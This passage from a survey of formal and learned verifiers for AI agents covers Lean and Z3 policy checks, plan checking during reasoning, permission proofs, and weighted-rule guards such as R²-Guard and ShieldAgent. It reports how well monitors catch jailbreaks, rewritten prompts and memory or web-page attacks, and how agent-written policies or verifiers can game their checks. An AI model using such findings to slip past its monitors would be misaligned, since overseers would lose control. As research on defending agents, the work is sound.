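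The verifiers can be ordinary Python programs. In the version that uses Lean, the model writes three things for each rule. For the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, they are:

- a formal statement of the rule;
- a function that takes a refund and returns true or false;
- a proof that the function returns true exactly when the refund obeys the formal statement.

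"Exactly when" means that the function approves every refund the formal rule permits and no others. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. Z3 can do the same check for some rules.

The proof doesn't show that the formal rules mean the same thing as the policy. To check that, a person compared each sentence of a telecom company's policy with its formal rule, and found no mismatches in 20 rules. Leaving this check to a person is sensible, because the formal rules are much shorter than the code. But this was one small policy, and comparing sentence by sentence can miss errors that depend on other parts of the text. ARc's rule about missed Ryanair flights matched its sentence but was still wrong, because the exceptions came much later.

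The telecom policy also had gaps. It let an agent add up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark accepted only 2 GB exactly. To find and fix such gaps, the researchers ran the agent on ten training tasks, read the traces (records of what it did), added the missing rules to the policy text, and generated the verifiers again. They tested the result on other tasks.

A third kind of verifier checks that the agent has finished the job, since an agent that does nothing complies with most policies. A small language model lists the tool calls that the customer's request requires, and the verifier checks that the agent has made them before the conversation ends.

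The agent keeps reasoning and making harmless calls while the checks run. The system holds a "write" call, which would change something, until its check is complete. If a check fails, the system discards everything the agent wrote after that point, adds an explanation, and lets the agent continue from there. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

The telecom test had 114 tasks, and the agent was Qwen3-30B. The table gives the average success rate over four runs, with all the customer's information supplied at the start.

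| Verifiers | Tasks completed correctly | Tokens, relative to no verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 100% |
| Customer's request only | 38.7% | 112% |
| Policy only | 42.1% | 117% |
| Policy and traces | 71.1% | 97% |
| Policy, traces and customer's request | 87.7% | 97% |
| The same three, with verifiers proved in Lean | 83.8% | 112% |

The written policy accounts for only 10 of the 55 percentage points gained, and rules found in the traces added 29 more. A company whose staff follow unwritten rules could benefit in the same way, but some of the rules found in the traces are specific to this benchmark, and a new company would have to find its own. The Lean version did slightly worse than the Python version, which people had checked by hand, but its proofs leave people with less code to read.

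Success was lower when the agent had to talk with a simulated customer who could also change settings, but the full system raised it from 24.6% to 55.3%. A stronger agent, GPT-5.4 Mini, improved from 71.5% to 94.7% on the version without the conversation. On a harder set of travel bookings, GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

Vague policies make the verifiers too strict. AgentSafetyBench, a test of whether agents avoid harmful actions, lists faults such as calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, but doesn't define "necessary". Verifiers generated from this list raised Qwen3-30B's safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, and extra checks for dangers in each request raised it to 72.3%. But on tasks that an agent could complete safely, the model's helpfulness score fell from 98.2% to 95.4% with the verifiers alone, and to 89.3% with the extra checks.

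### SafeInferCom

A robot can't lift a block that has another block on top, so whether a plan works depends on the order of its moves. The usual approach is to let a language model finish a plan, then check it and ask for another if it fails. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan while the model is still reasoning about it.

Their system watches for words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". At up to 20 of these points, it pauses the model and saves its exact state. On a separate branch, the same model writes out the plan that its reasoning implies so far, without correcting or completing it. A conventional program called VAL then checks this provisional plan against a formal description of the task. The system discards the branch and does one of four things:

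- If the plan is valid, meaning that it can be carried out and reaches the goal, the system stops the model and returns the plan.
- If the plan breaks no rule but doesn't reach the goal yet, the model continues from its saved state. If it tries to finish at this point, the system tells it to keep going.
- If the plan breaks a rule, the system tells the model which step fails and why.
- If the same kind of violation appears at three checkpoints in a row, the system tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

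Stopping early is worthwhile because a model can find a correct plan and then abandon it. In a set of problems about lifts carrying passengers, the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, failed 32 times out of 100. In 27 of those failures, it had already found a valid plan. This was much rarer in the other four sets, where it happened in only 2 of 54 failures combined.

The table gives success rates on 500 problems for three sizes of the same model, and times for the largest. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of the problems finished.

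| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B | Mean time (32B) | 95th percentile (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% | 132 s | 276 s |
| Stop at a valid plan, no other feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% | not reported | not reported |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% | 130 s | 357 s |
| Feedback on finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 151 s | 329 s |
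| SafeInferCom within each round | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 116 s | 288 s |

With the 14B model, SafeInferCom alone did worse than checking finished plans, and with the 32B model it did about the same. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. With the 32B model, the combination was also the fastest on average, because stopping at a valid plan saves time that the model would have spent on more reasoning or another round.

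Fast Downward, a classical planning program, solved all 500 problems, so tasks like these don't require a language model. The method makes more sense where a program can check plans but no ready-made program can find them. Xu and colleagues give the example of VirtualHome, a simulated household. There, the 14B model's success rate rose from 20% to 59% with SafeInferCom, but it wrote about 3.6 times as many tokens. With the combination, its success rate rose to 69%, and it wrote about 6.4 times the original number of tokens.

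Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the world is fully observable and predictable, the task has an explicit formal description, and VAL checks plans correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in describing the scene, omissions from the formal model, or failures of perception and movement. In their demonstration with a real robot arm, another AI model turned a photograph of blocks into the formal starting state. If that model had misread the photograph, VAL could have approved a plan for the wrong arrangement.

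### Proofs about permissions

A monitor can check only the actions an agent proposes, but some questions are better answered by considering every action the agent could take. Suppose an agent that handles refunds asks for wider access to the order system, and a manager has to decide whether the new permissions are too broad. The permissions may cover millions of possible requests, so the manager can't review them one at a time.

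A solver can settle the matter with the test that it uses for entailment. The operator first writes down a boundary, which is the most that the agent may ever do. The solver then looks for an action *x* such that

the new permissions allow *x*, and the boundary does not allow *x*

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every permitted action lies within the boundary. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns a permitted action that lies outside the boundary. For example, the boundary might let the agent read orders and create refunds, while the agent asks to write to any address under "/orders". The solver might then return "cancel order 1182", so the manager can see what is wrong with the request.

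NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a secure environment for running agents, has a prover and a runtime monitor called the supervisor. The prover checks a set of permissions, including any that come from connected services. The supervisor runs outside the agent's own process and checks outgoing requests against the policy. It can let an agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same interface. It also holds the real passwords and keys, and adds them to a request only after the request passes the check.

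The need for such proofs grows with the number of permission changes. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents them as a way to reason about permission changes in long-running agents. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces similar proofs, also based on Z3, for policies written in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that AI agents now write policies themselves. An agent can write a policy that passes all existing tests but fails on inputs they don't cover, whereas a proof covers every input the formal model can represent.

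Whether the solver can always settle the comparison depends on the permission language. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) argues for adopting Cedar, an open policy language, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable and partly because Cedar offers a path to temporal policies. A plain list of permissions can allow or forbid refunds, but it can't express the rule that refunds are allowed only after verification, which depends on what has happened so far. Even an agent proven to stay within its permissions can misuse them, for example by refunding the wrong order.

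### Clicks and keystrokes

Checking each action in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A tool call such as "refund order 1182, $40" shows what it will do, but "click at position 412, 630" doesn't. The monitor has to identify the button at that position, from the page's underlying code or with a model that reads the screenshot, and then work out what it does. A "Continue" button may open another form or place the order. The page can also change between the check and the click.

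One practical compromise is to let the agent scroll and move between pages freely, and to hold for checking only the actions that might commit it to something, such as submitting a form, sending a message or deleting a file. Sorting actions this way requires judging what they mean. ShieldAgent, described in the next section, handles web actions with weighted rules. Another option is to check the effect of a click instead of the click itself. When the agent presses "Confirm refund" in a browser, the browser sends a request to the company's server, and a monitor like OpenShell's supervisor can block that request whatever the button looked like. But the request may lack the context that a rule needs, such as whether the customer has passed an identity check. Local programs may send no request, so the operator also has to restrict file access.

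### When the monitor has the wrong facts

All of these methods need an accurate record of the situation, but they obtain it in different ways, and errors in it have different consequences for each method.

| Method | What it can stop | Where its facts come from | Cost | Effect of a wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state refund machine | A refund before verification | Tool results | Almost none | It blocks a proper refund or allows an improper one |
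| RvLLM | Nothing by itself; it reports conflicts | Text, as a language model reads it | 1.6 to 16 seconds per railway scenario | A missed violation or a false alarm |
| interwhen | A tool call that changes something | Tool calls, and values that a small model takes from messages | Few or no extra tokens in the telecom test; up to 9 points of helpfulness on AgentSafetyBench | A wrong verdict; if a fact is missing, the call goes ahead |
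| SafeInferCom | A plan that fails the formal task | A provisional plan drafted by the model | Similar average time, but longer delays in the worst cases | Misleading feedback, or a valid plan for the wrong scene |
| OpenShell | A request outside the agent's permissions | The request itself | A check on each request and a proof for each policy change | A permission missing from the formal model escapes the proof |

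Xu and colleagues compared SafeInferCom's provisional plans with their own reading of the reasoning at 128 checkpoints and found that 87.5% agreed. A plan that doesn't match the reasoning may lead to unhelpful feedback, but it can't cause a false acceptance, because the system returns the same plan that VAL checked.

In interwhen, tool names and arguments have a fixed format, and comparing 14,587 calls with the correct values revealed no errors. The small model also made no errors in extracting 398 values from customers' messages. These are excellent results for account numbers and countries, but they don't show how well the model would extract a vaguer fact, such as whether a customer has agreed to a charge. When a value is missing, the verifier returns "unknown" and the call proceeds as if there were no verifier. For a payment, an operator might prefer to treat "unknown" as a refusal and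 accept that the agent will complete fewer tasks.

False alarms can do more harm than missed violations. *interwhen* includes a simple mathematical model that shows why. At each step, a run that has followed the rules so far goes wrong with probability *d*, and a run that has gone wrong recovers with probability *r*. Over a long run, the share of time spent in compliance is

*r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

With hypothetical values of *d* = 0.1 for the chance of going wrong and *r* = 0.2 for the chance of recovery, compliance is 67%. Adding a verifier that catches half of the violations, with feedback that repairs 80% of those it catches, raises the chance of recovery to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and compliance to 83%. But if the verifier also raises a false alarm at half of the good steps, and half of those false alarms cause the agent to go wrong, the chance of going wrong rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5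 × 0.5 = 0.3. Compliance then drops to 62.5%, which is worse than with no verifier.

For two telecom rules that could be checked completely from the logs, the researchers measured no missed violations or false alarms, and compliance rose from 62% to 100%. Where a verifier is likely to misread the situation, they suggest milder feedback, asking the agent to consider a correction only if it seems appropriate. That can work for comments on an agent's reasoning, but a monitor holding a payment still has to release or refuse it.

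## Logical rules learned from data

A person who writes a rule slightly too broadly causes the same false alarm every time the situation comes up. Records of past cases can help to correct this. The systems in this section use such records to learn one of three things:

- how much weight to give a rule that a person or a language model has already written;
- a classifier, trained on a formal verifier's verdicts, for cases the formal verifier can't process;
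- the rule itself.

### Weighted rules

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, introduced a popular way to attach weights to logical rules. It assigns a probability to every "world", meaning every way of marking the relevant statements true or false. In ordinary logic, a world that breaks a rule is impossible. In Markov logic, it is only less probable:

*P*(world) = exp(*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …) ÷ *Z*

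Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first rule, *n*₁ is the number of times the world satisfies it, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a rule about a single message, *n* is 1 or 0, so breaking one of weight 2 makes a world *e*² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than an otherwise equal world that keeps it. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) calls a rule with a finite weight a soft constraint and a rule with an infinite weight a hard constraint.

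Suppose one detector gives a message a 0.6 probability of containing self-harm instructions, and another gives it a 0.4 probability of being unsafe. These probabilities are inconsistent because self-harm instructions are always unsafe. The rule "self-harm instructions imply unsafe", with weight 2, adjusts them. The table treats the two detectors as independent.

| Self-harm instructions? | Unsafe? | Probability from the detectors | Rule | After multiplying by *e*² if the rule holds | Final probability |
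|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Holds | 1.77 | 34.8% |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Broken | 0.36 | 7.1% |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Holds | 1.18 | 23.2% |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Holds | 1.77 | 34.8% |

The two "unsafe" rows add up to 58%, so the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.4 to about 0.58. It also lowers the probability of self-harm instructions from 0.6 to 0.42, because a message that is probably safe is less likely to contain them. Even an infinite weight, which would eliminate the row that breaks the rule, would raise "unsafe" only to 0.625, because the detectors are uncertain.

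### R²-Guard

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses this calculation to check messages to and from language models. Detectors from three existing moderation systems estimate a probability for each harmful category and for "unsafe" as a whole. People write direct rules, which connect a category to "unsafe", as in the example, and indirect rules, which connect categories to each other ("self-harm instructions imply self-harm"). R²-Guard fills in a table like the one above for all the statements at once and adds up the unsafe rows.

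The table doubles in size with each new statement, so 20 statements need more than a million rows. A faster version groups related categories and works through one group at a time. It took 6 milliseconds per message instead of 112, with the same average score.

Kang and Li learn the weights either from real messages that people have labelled or from simulated data. To simulate the data, they generate random category scores, discard combinations that contradict the rules, and label a case unsafe if any category scores above 0.5. The two methods did about equally well on the two datasets that allowed a comparison. Simulation can therefore save a lot of labelling, but the result also suggests that the weights encode little information about harmful messages, because the simulated labels reflect only the assumption that a message in any bad category is unsafe.

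The table below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The middle column gives results for a method that uses the same detectors as R²-Guard but takes only the highest category score.

| Test set | LlamaGuard (a trained moderation model) | Same detectors, highest score | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.788 | 0.876 | 0.926 |
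| ToxicChat | 0.698 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.765 | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.772 | 0.816 | 0.869 |

The gain over the middle column is the best evidence that the rules help, because the detectors are the same and the gain appears on every test set. Scores are lowest on TwinSafety, which Kang and Li built from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that differ by only a few words. Rules about categories can't help much if the detectors misclassify the prompt.

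Kang and Li also tested R²-Guard on jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to slip past safeguards. It flagged 98.7% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 74.7% for the same detectors without rules. But every prompt in this test was harmful, so a verifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how many harmless prompts R²-Guard would flag. The rules could increase that number, because rules of the form "category implies unsafe", with positive weights, can only raise the detector's own estimate for "unsafe". A later system that combines detectors with probabilistic rules, *PL-Guard* (2026), greatly reduced harmful answers on XSTest but refused more harmless requests.

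Two other attacks, in which a language model rewrites the whole prompt, were much more successful. R²-Guard flagged 58.1% of the prompts from one and 37.5% from the other. Kang and Li object that some rewritten prompts were no longer very harmful, for example when "grab the gun" became "grab the water gun".

### ShieldAgent

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, apply weighted rules to the actions of web agents. GPT-4o extracts separate policies from documents such as the GitLab company handbook, and then turns each policy into rules in temporal logic. One policy forbids users to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation. The rule for deletion is:

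(confidential data and not authorised) ⇒ not delete

GPT-4o then revises the rules repeatedly, splitting those that are vague or compound and merging duplicates. Experts can correct the result, which seems wise because, on one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

ShieldAgent groups the rules by action into "rule circuits", so that when an agent proposes to delete something, only the rules connected with deletion need checking. To find out whether each condition is true, it can search the agent's earlier steps, put a yes-or-no question to a small model, or call a moderation service. Code checks each rule, and the Markov formula combines the results. ShieldAgent compares the world in which the agent acts with the world in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

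*P*(the agent acts) − *P*(the agent doesn't act) ≥ *ε*

The operator chooses the threshold *ε*. These hypothetical cases use a threshold of −0.5:

| Case | *P*(acts) | *P*(doesn't act) | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action breaks no rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Allow |
| It breaks a rule of weight 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 | Allow |
| It breaks a rule of weight 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.76 | Block |
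| It breaks a rule of weight 2, but a rule of weight 1 requires it | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.46 | Allow |

If every relevant rule is a prohibition, doing nothing breaks none of them, so the difference can't be above zero. A positive threshold would then block every action, and a threshold of zero would block any action that breaks a rule with a positive weight, however small. The size of the weights therefore matters only when the threshold is negative or when some rule favours the action.

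Chen and colleagues learn a weight for each rule from actions labelled safe or unsafe. If safe actions often break a rule, training lowers its weight. They weight the rules because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing every rule absolutely would cause many false alarms.

For testing, they collected 3,110 runs of a web agent on six kinds of website. Half were safe, and in the other half an attack on the agent's memory or the web page had made the agent break a policy. Each cell below gives the result for memory attacks first and web-page attacks second. GuardAgent is an earlier system in which one language-model agent checks another.

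| Verifier | Accuracy | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy at once | 73.3% / 75.8% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 31.5% / 31.5% | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82.0% / 81.6% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 69.0% / 75.0% | 75.3 / 80.1 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% / 84.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% | 55.9% / 70.0% | 62.3 / 58.7 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% / 91.7% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 92.7% | 31.1 / 33.8 |

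The second row shows why it is hard to enforce many rules strictly. That verifier flags a run as soon as GPT-4o marks one rule as broken, so small error rates add up. With 20 rules and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it would flag 18% of safe runs. ShieldAgent avoids most of these errors, but it also has search tools, specially trained checking models and a memory of earlier checks, so the weights may explain only part of this result.

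ShieldAgent also led on three existing benchmarks. For one of them, AgentHarm, the caption to the detailed results states that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 and gives no reason. Altering measurements is strange, though a change this small doesn't affect the conclusion.

Finally, Chen and colleagues let each verifier advise the agent while it worked. With ShieldAgent, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64% on average across the six websites, and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a policy, even though ShieldAgent's accuracy was above 90%.

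### RepV

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a formal model and decides whether all of them satisfy a temporal-logic formula. It can't use a rule that exists only in English. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, train a classifier on a model checker's verdicts to cover such rules:

1. A language model called the interpreter reads a robot's plan and an English rule. It decides whether the plan complies and explains why.
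2. During training, the model checker NuSMV decides the same question from a formal version of the rule.
3. A small neural network, the projector, turns the plan and the explanation into a point in a ten-dimensional space. Training separates the cases where the interpreter agreed with the model checker from those where it didn't.
4. For a new plan and rule, RepV looks only at where the point falls. It keeps the interpreter's verdict if the point is on the "agreed" side and reverses it otherwise.

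Yang and colleagues call the two sides "safe" and "unsafe", which is confusing because a plan that breaks a rule counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly reports the violation.

In one example, a program for driving across an intersection had to obey the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". The interpreter classified the program as non-compliant. RepV reversed this verdict because the point representing the case was closer to the centre of the "disagreed" group (a distance of 1.10) than to the centre of the "agreed" group (1.25). RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that the program complied, and the model checker confirmed that it did.

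To get this probability, Yang and colleagues use a separate calibration set of 400 cases that the model checker has also decided. They measure the distance *d* from the new point to the nearest centre and compute

probability = 1 − (wrong-group cases within *d* of that centre ÷ all cases within *d* of it)

The theorem is an equivalent statement in terms of distributions. If 200 calibration cases lie within *d* and six of them belong to the other group, the probability is 97%.

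That number is an average over all cases within *d*, including those close to the centre, but the new point lies at the edge. If all six errors were among the 20 outermost cases, the error rate near the new point would be 30% rather than 3%. The driving example was almost as close to one centre as to the other, so 97.1% may be much too high. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a new kind of robot or rule can break that assumption.

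In tests of 200 pairs of plans and rules each, RepV nonetheless agreed with the model checker in at least 95% of cases for a simulated car and a similar ground robot, and in at least 90% for a walking robot and a drone, whose plans and rules it had not seen in training. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, did up to 15% worse working alone. RepV's interpreter in the driving demonstration was GPT-o1-mini, so a better interpreter may explain part of the difference.

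When a formal rule exists, the model checker is the better choice because it took less than 0.1 seconds per plan, while RepV took about 2.5 seconds. RepV is useful for rules that nobody has formalised, but its accuracy on those rules can't be checked against a model checker's verdicts.

### Learning the rule itself

Researchers can also learn new rules from records of what agents did. In *interwhen*, they read such records themselves. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates this with inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest combination of given conditions that is true of every positive example and no negative one.

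AutoSpec starts from an expert's rules, a set of runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of 16 to 24 conditions that a program can test, such as "reads credentials". It then repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules and collects the mistakes, both safe runs that the rules flag and unsafe runs that they miss.
2. Inductive logic programming finds the conditions that best separate the two kinds of mistake.
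3. AutoSpec uses these conditions to generate edits. It can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
4. It tests every edited version on the labelled runs and keeps the best one, if that is an improvement.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs and one rule, "flag any network call". In the first round, nine of the false alarms turn out to be package managers downloading software. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers, which raises precision to 75%. In the second round, it finds one attack that the rule missed, because the script reached the network indirectly. The script read credentials and contacted an outside server, so AutoSpec adds a second rule. The result is:

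flag if (network call and not package manager) or (reads credentials and contacts an outside server)

A reader can quickly understand this rule and see where it might fail. For example, AutoSpec's rules apply to one step at a time, but the attack read the credentials in one step and contacted the server in another. The new rule would therefore miss the attack unless the programmer had written one of its conditions to look back at earlier steps. Ma and colleagues allow such conditions but leave proper temporal rules to future work.

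They tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The experts' rules were poor in opposite ways. In the code test, they caught 97% of unsafe runs, but only 54% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. In the robot test, they raised no false alarms but caught only 33% of unsafe runs. When AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs, its results on the other 30% were:

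| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 100% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Household robots | 80.0% | 88.9% | 84.2% |

Recall here means the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag. Ma and colleagues highlight higher F1 scores of 98% and 93%, but the second counts all 52 unsafe robot runs in the dataset, including those used to learn the rules. The code test may also be too easy, because a language model generated its safe runs with instructions to avoid triggering the security conditions, and AutoSpec builds its rules from such conditions.

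The rules' readability is an advantage. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each verifier. They gave AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 and a language-model classifier 2.7.

### Missing exceptions, changing use and noise

AutoSpec's exception for package managers was correct for every run in the example, but it would also let a package manager upload stolen files unless the second rule caught the theft. A handwritten rule such as "never send private files outside the company" would cover this case even if its author had never seen it. A learner keeps the simplest rule that fits its examples, and the examples don't show which simplifications are dangerous.

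People also change how they use an agent, and a learned weight may not suit the new conditions. In Markov logic, even a longer session can make a weight unsuitable, because the formula counts a rule once for every object it applies to. For example, if a hypothetical rule that opening a confidential file implies a risky session has weight 0.1, opening one such file multiplies the odds of "risky" by 1.1, but opening a hundred multiplies them by about 22,000. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, prove that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can completely change how some networks behave when there are many objects. Dividing the weights by the number of objects removes this problem, but then the weights hardly matter when there are many objects.

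One response is to keep learning rules from new feedback. The verifier in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with no rules, then adds and revises them after each batch of feedback. A language model proposes changes, and a program rejects any set of rules in which two could give opposite verdicts on the same action. A rule takes effect only after enough cases have supported it: 13 if none contradicts it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. When no active rule applies, VEPA abstains, and a language model can decide instead.

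By the last round, active rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions on three benchmarks. On a mixture of the three, later revisions reversed 3.8% of initially correct decisions, compared with 7.5% and 8.5% for two systems that store lessons in ordinary language. This is good evidence that explicit rules can be revised without undoing too many correct decisions.

The evidence requirement is weaker than it looks. Thirteen supporting cases make it only slightly more likely than not that a rule's error rate is below 5%. On the same assumptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 19%, and an operator would need 58 cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. VEPA also counts the cases that the language model was given when it proposed the rule, and these tend to support it.

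Learned rules are supposed to tolerate noise well. When Nguyen and colleagues reversed 10% of the feedback labels, VEPA still had the highest F1, at about 0.81 compared with 0.77 for the next best. But this score includes only actions that VEPA's active rules covered. With that many labels reversed, even a perfect rule appears wrong 10% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so it should eventually lose its authority. VEPA would then abstain more often, and the F1 score would not reflect those abstentions.

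Weighted rules tolerate labeling errors better, since a few wrong labels only shift the weights a little. They can also handle contradictions, such as the one between the two Ryanair rules that made ARc return "impossible" for a passenger whom the airline had turned away. If the rule denying the refund had weight 2 and the rule granting it had weight 3, Markov logic would correctly favor the refund, with a 73% probability that the passenger is eligible. With the weights swapped, it would wrongly give a 73% probability that the passenger is ineligible. That could easily happen if the training data contained many passengers who missed their flights and few whom the airline had turned away. In both cases, nobody would learn that the rule denying the refund lacked an exception, which ARc's verdict had exposed.

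Explicit weights still have an advantage over leaving a language model to balance the rules. *RLIE* (2025), which fits weights to rules that a language model proposes, describes prompt-based combination as unstable when rules are numerous or conflict. A weighted sum is also unaffected by the order of the rules, whereas in *LPG* (2026), reordering the list of policies changed accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points for trained verifiers that read the policies but give a verdict without reasoning first.

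Losing certainty is less acceptable for some rules than for others. With soft weights, enough reasons in favour of a payment can outweigh the rule that the agent must verify the customer first. An operator can prevent this by giving that rule an infinite weight and learning the weights of the rest. But if two rules with infinite weight conflict, no world satisfies both, so *Z* is zero and the formula is undefined.

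## Language models as verifiers, and the effect of optimizing against them

ShieldAgent uses language models to establish facts, then applies weighted rules to reach a verdict. A language model can also give the verdict itself, which lets it check requirements that nobody has stated as exact rules, such as whether a proof is rigorous. The only assurance for such a verdict is the model's measured reliability, which may no longer hold once another system adapts its outputs to the verifier.

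### Four designs

| Design | What it returns | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer scorer | One probability for a whole solution | Solutions with known right or wrong final answers |
| Step scorer | A label or score for each step | Step labels from people, sampling or a proof assistant |
| Judge with written criteria | Yes or no for each criterion | Often nothing beyond general training, since the prompt contains the criteria |
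| Critic with a checked critique | A list of faults and a score | Experts' scores for proofs and for critiques of proofs |

A final-answer scorer, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues built for arithmetic problems, is the easiest to train because a program can produce the labels. A step scorer needs a label for every step. People supplied about 800,000 of these labels for the PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd avoids human labeling by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. This method doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare.

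*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label the steps of proofs. A language model writes a proof in which each English step comes with Lean code meant to carry it out, and Lean checks the code. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failing step and all later ones are labelled incorrect. Another model call judges whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code, and the researchers keep a failed proof only if the mathematics seems to be wrong. This gave them 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

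They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to label the English steps without seeing any Lean. Its reward depends on the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. On a proof with both kinds of step, giving every step the same label makes this product zero.

Results in the table are percentages. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two, so guessing scores 50%.

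| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench: proofs with every step labelled correctly | PRMBench: first error identified | ProcessBench: F1 | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 48.2 | 42.5 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on people's labels | 60.3 | 43.3 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean's labels | 74.7 | 47.4 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 47.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
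| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 47.6 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

With training, the small model became nearly as good as much larger ones at finding wrong steps, but it remained far worse than them at judging olympiad proofs. Every model identified the first error in fewer than half of the PRMBench cases.

The LeanPRM-Bench scores are harder to interpret because some labels are probably wrong. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labeled with the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it judged 26 correct. In those cases, Lean had apparently rejected the code for a correct step, and the model sorting the failures had classified the failure as a mathematical error.

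### Judges with written criteria

A list of criteria for a judge is often called a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and one criterion. Two groups of people labelled each pair independently, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding agents' work, with 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding work against the same final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as a human annotator. The coding records were harder for almost every model, perhaps because they were about seven times as long and the evidence was scattered through them.

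A language model judge can check a reply against the wrong requirement. In one example, simplified from a real case, the criterion is that an agent must not quote or paraphrase its instructions. A user asks the agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses but reveals a confidential instruction while explaining why. The judge passes the reply because the agent kept the key secret.

These results apply to clear criteria, since Peng and colleagues removed those that were ambiguous or impossible to check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports accuracies of only about 70% to 80% on medical and chemistry answers. Errors also add up over a long list of criteria, as they do with rules.

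In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

### A critique that is itself checked

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, train a verifier to explain what is wrong with a proof. Experts first score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives its own score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, its reward is

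1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This rewards the verifier for the right score even if it invented the faults. Experts therefore also grade a sample of critiques, and the researchers train a "meta-verifier" to do the same. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is then the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.

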